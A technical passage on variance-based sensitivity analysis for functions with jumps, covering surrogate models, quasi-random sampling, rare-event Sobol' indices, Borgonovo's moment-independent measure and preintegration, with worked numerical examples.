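Fitting a smooth surrogate to the jump and differentiating the surrogate doesn't solve the problem either. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (Wycoff, 2023) shows that the result depends on the sample size. If we sample a unit step at $n$ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and join the points with straight lines, one segment has a slope of $n - 1$ and the rest are flat. The mean squared slope is therefore $n - 1$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

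This can reverse a ranking. Wycoff fitted Gaussian processes to the sum of a unit jump at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $6(x_2 - 0.5)^2$, with both inputs uniform. The gradient-based measure ranked $x_2$ first with up to 30 sample points and $x_1$ first with 40 or more. The total-effect indices are 0.56 for $x_1$ and 0.44 for $x_2$, and a larger sample only makes their estimates more accurate.

### Surrogates and quasi-random points

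Surrogates can also give wrong Sobol' indices even when no one differentiates them. In *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis*, Ben Said, Alfonsi and colleagues (2025) fitted polynomials to a step function of one uniformly distributed input. Raising the degree reduced the total error, but the fitted curve kept oscillating near the jump (the Gibbs phenomenon).

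With many inputs, the more serious problem is that low-degree polynomials miss high-order interactions. For the step with 100 equal weights, the best polynomial of degree four or less explains 74% of the variance, but its mean dimension is 1.28, compared with 9.0 for the step. Even when computed exactly, the polynomial's indices are therefore too small by a factor of seven, and no amount of training data would correct them at that degree.

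To handle jumps, Ben Said and colleagues split the input space into boxes, as a decision tree does, and fit a separate polynomial in each box. They can still calculate the Sobol' indices directly from the fitted weights. The method works well for a jump that follows one of the input axes. A slanted boundary requires many boxes, and they used 16 for an example with only two inputs. A boundary that depends on hundreds of pixels at once would probably need far too many.

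Costa and colleagues compared kernel estimators, which average over neighbouring points in an existing sample, with pick-freeze sampling. On a smooth test function, the kernel estimators clearly outperformed standard pick-freeze sampling. The other test used three standard normal inputs and the function

$$X_1\,\mathbf{1}\{X_3 < 0\} + X_2^2\,\mathbf{1}\{X_3 > 0\} + X_3,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Its total-effect indices are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.79. The kernel estimators failed to find the correct indices, while both pick-freeze methods still gave good results. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the jump, because the kernel methods also assume inputs with a limited range and normal inputs have none. Still, it supports the use of direct sampling when a user doesn't know how smooth a network's output is.

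Quasi-random points lose most of their guaranteed advantage at a jump. With $n$ points, the mean squared error of an average can fall almost as fast as $1/n^3$ for a smooth function with few important interactions, compared with $1/n$ for ordinary random points. For a general jump, Hoyt and Owen cite a rate of

$$n^{-1 - 1/(2d-1)},$$

leaving aside a logarithmic factor. With 100 inputs, a thousand times as many points would then divide the mean squared error by about 1,035, against 1,000 for random points. The guarantee is better if the boundary is parallel to most of the axes, because only the remaining inputs count towards $d$. Users lose little by trying quasi-random points, since the error of a suitably randomized sequence can't be much larger than that of random sampling.

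### Rare events

Thresholds often mark rare events, such as a failure in an engineering system or an unusually dangerous output from a network. Redrawing an input starts such an event as often as it ends one, so the flip formula becomes

$$T_i = \frac{P(\text{redrawing } X_i \text{ ends the event} \mid \text{the event occurs})}{1 - p}.$$

When $p$ is small, an input's index is nearly the share of events that would disappear if we redrew that input. An event that requires unusual values of several inputs usually disappears when we redraw any one of them, so all of those inputs have a high index.

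Lemaître and colleagues showed this with the Ishigami function from the previous section, defining failure as an output below $-7$, which occurred in 614 of 100,000 random cases. The table compares the function's exact indices with the indices they estimated for failure.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, total-effect index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| Failure, first-order index | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
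| Failure, total-effect index | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Failure requires a negative $X_1$, an $X_2$ near 0 or $\pm\pi$, and an $X_3$ near either end of its range. Because all three conditions are necessary and no single input can cause a failure, the total-effect indices are high and the first-order indices are small. Redrawing $X_3$ ends about 92% of failures, and redrawing $X_2$ ends 67%. $X_3$ had the lowest total-effect index for the output but has the highest for failure, so indices for a network's score may be a poor guide to what causes its rare errors.

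Lemaître and colleagues object that the total-effect indices don't distinguish between the inputs. The indices describe the function correctly, but an engineer learns little about where failures occur from three high values. They propose changing the distribution of one input at a time, for example by shifting its mean, and reporting the relative change in the failure probability. This takes no new model runs, because they can reweight the failures already in the sample.

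Unlike the total-effect index, the result has a sign. In their example with a threshold of 16, raising the mean of the input with weight 4 from 0 to 1 increases the failure probability from 1.4% to 5.0%. The same shift for the input with weight −6 lowers it to 0.1%. For the Ishigami function, reducing the variance of $X_3$ makes failures much rarer. However, the user has to choose the shifts, and there is no obvious way to make them equivalent for inputs with different distributions.

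Estimating indices for rare events can take a very large number of runs. According to Monteiro and colleagues, an event with probability $10^{-r}$ needs about $10^{r+2}$ random samples just to estimate its probability to within 10%. Papaioannou and Straub used 100 million rows to compute reference indices for the collapse of a steel frame, which had a probability of 0.0005.

Papaioannou and Straub avoid this computation by approximating the failure boundary with flat surfaces, one for each way the structure can fail. They can then calculate the indices from probabilities of the normal distribution, without running the model again. For the frame, the total-effect indices agreed very well with the reference values. But the approximation depends on finding the right points on the boundary. Lemaître and colleagues tried a similar method on the Ishigami function, whose failures lie in six separate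 regions, and got a failure probability of 0.54 instead of 0.006. A network's errors may well be scattered across separate regions too.

Ehre and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only a set of failures. Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure at a given value of $X_i$ from how common that value is among failures compared with all cases. First-order indices require estimating the distribution of only one input at a time, but total-effect indices require the joint distribution of all the other inputs, which limits the method to problems with few inputs.

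### When variance is a poor summary

The variance of a yes-or-no output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the event, so it is the same for the event and its opposite. The indices for "the network gives a dangerous answer" are therefore identical to those for "the network gives a safe answer", even if one happens only once in a million cases. The auditor has to report $p$ separately, because two networks can have the same indices and very different failure rates.

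If an output's tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, its Sobol' indices don't exist. The ratio of two independent standard normal inputs is an example. A program would still print estimates for it, but they would keep changing as the sample grew and would depend mostly on the few cases with a denominator closest to zero. If the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not, the indices exist, but the usual formula for their sampling error does not apply.

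Moment-independent measures avoid both the variance and its assumptions by comparing whole distributions. Borgonovo's index, one of the alternatives that Monteiro and colleagues mention, is

$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \big|h(y) - h(y \mid X_i)\big|\,dy\right],$$

where $h(y)$ is the density of the output and $h(y \mid X_i)$ is its density once we know $X_i$. The index lies between 0 and 1, and it is zero if knowing the input never changes the distribution of the output.

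In the earlier function, one input moves the output up or down by 0.32 every time, and another adds 10 in one case out of a thousand. Both inputs have a Sobol' index of about 0.5. Borgonovo's index (with sums in place of the integral) is 0.5 for the first and 0.002 for the second. Borgonovo's index better describes what drives the typical output, but it is worse for an engineer who worries about the rare case.

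The measure is also unaffected by any one-to-one rescaling of the output. A raw score and its sigmoid have the same $\delta_i$, however steep the sigmoid, while their total-effect indices can differ greatly. For a weighted sum of normal inputs with small weights, $\delta_j$ is about $|\theta_j|/\pi$. Thresholding the sum at 0 changes it only slightly, to exactly $\arcsin(|\theta_j|)/\pi$. The ratio between two inputs with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 is therefore about 10:1 in every row of the earlier table.

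However, $\delta_i$ can miss interactions. For a yes-or-no output, it simplifies to the average distance between $p$ and the probability of the event given $X_i$. For the parity of ten bits, knowing one bit never changes that probability, so all ten bits have a $\delta_i$ of zero and a total-effect index of 1. HSIC, the dependence measure used for heatmaps, can also miss interactions when applied to one input at a time. These measures can supplement total-effect indices, but a user who relied on them alone might delete an input that the decision depends on.

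### Smoothing the jump by preintegration

Preintegration removes a jump by averaging over one input exactly, with a formula or a fine grid, before sampling the others. If we average the step function over $x_\ell$, where $\theta_\ell$ is positive, the result is

$$\bar f(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{j \neq \ell} \theta_j x_j}{\theta_\ell}\right),$$

which is the steep continuous function from above with $k = \sqrt{1 - \theta_\ell^2}/\theta_\ell$.

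The effect of preintegration depends on which input we average over. With 100 equal weights, $k$ is about 10 and the mean dimension falls from 9.0 to 4.1. The mean dimension after preintegration still grows as $\sqrt{d}$ when the weights are equal. Hoyt and Owen say that preintegration slightly raises the mean dimension in the equal-weights case, but they compare the result with the misprinted formula for the original step. If one input has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and 99 others share the rest equally, averaging over the large one gives $k = 1$, and the mean dimension falls from 7.0 to 1.10. It stays near 1.10 however many small inputs we add.

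Preintegration makes averages easier to compute, particularly with quasi-random points, but it changes the function. The indices of $\bar f$ leave out $x_\ell$ and all its interactions, so they are not the indices of the original decision. They can still provide the missing index, because the variance that disappears is exactly the part that involves $x_\ell$:

$$T_\ell = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{p(1-p)},$$

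where $q$ is the probability that the output is 1 given all the inputs except $x_\ell$.

For 100 equal weights, averaging $q(1-q)$ takes about a third as many rows as counting flips with the Jansen estimator for the same accuracy. But for a general network there is no known formula for $q$, so the user must search along $x_\ell$ for every point where the decision changes, and there may be several. If the search takes more than about six model evaluations per row, counting flips needs fewer evaluations in total, since it uses only two per row.
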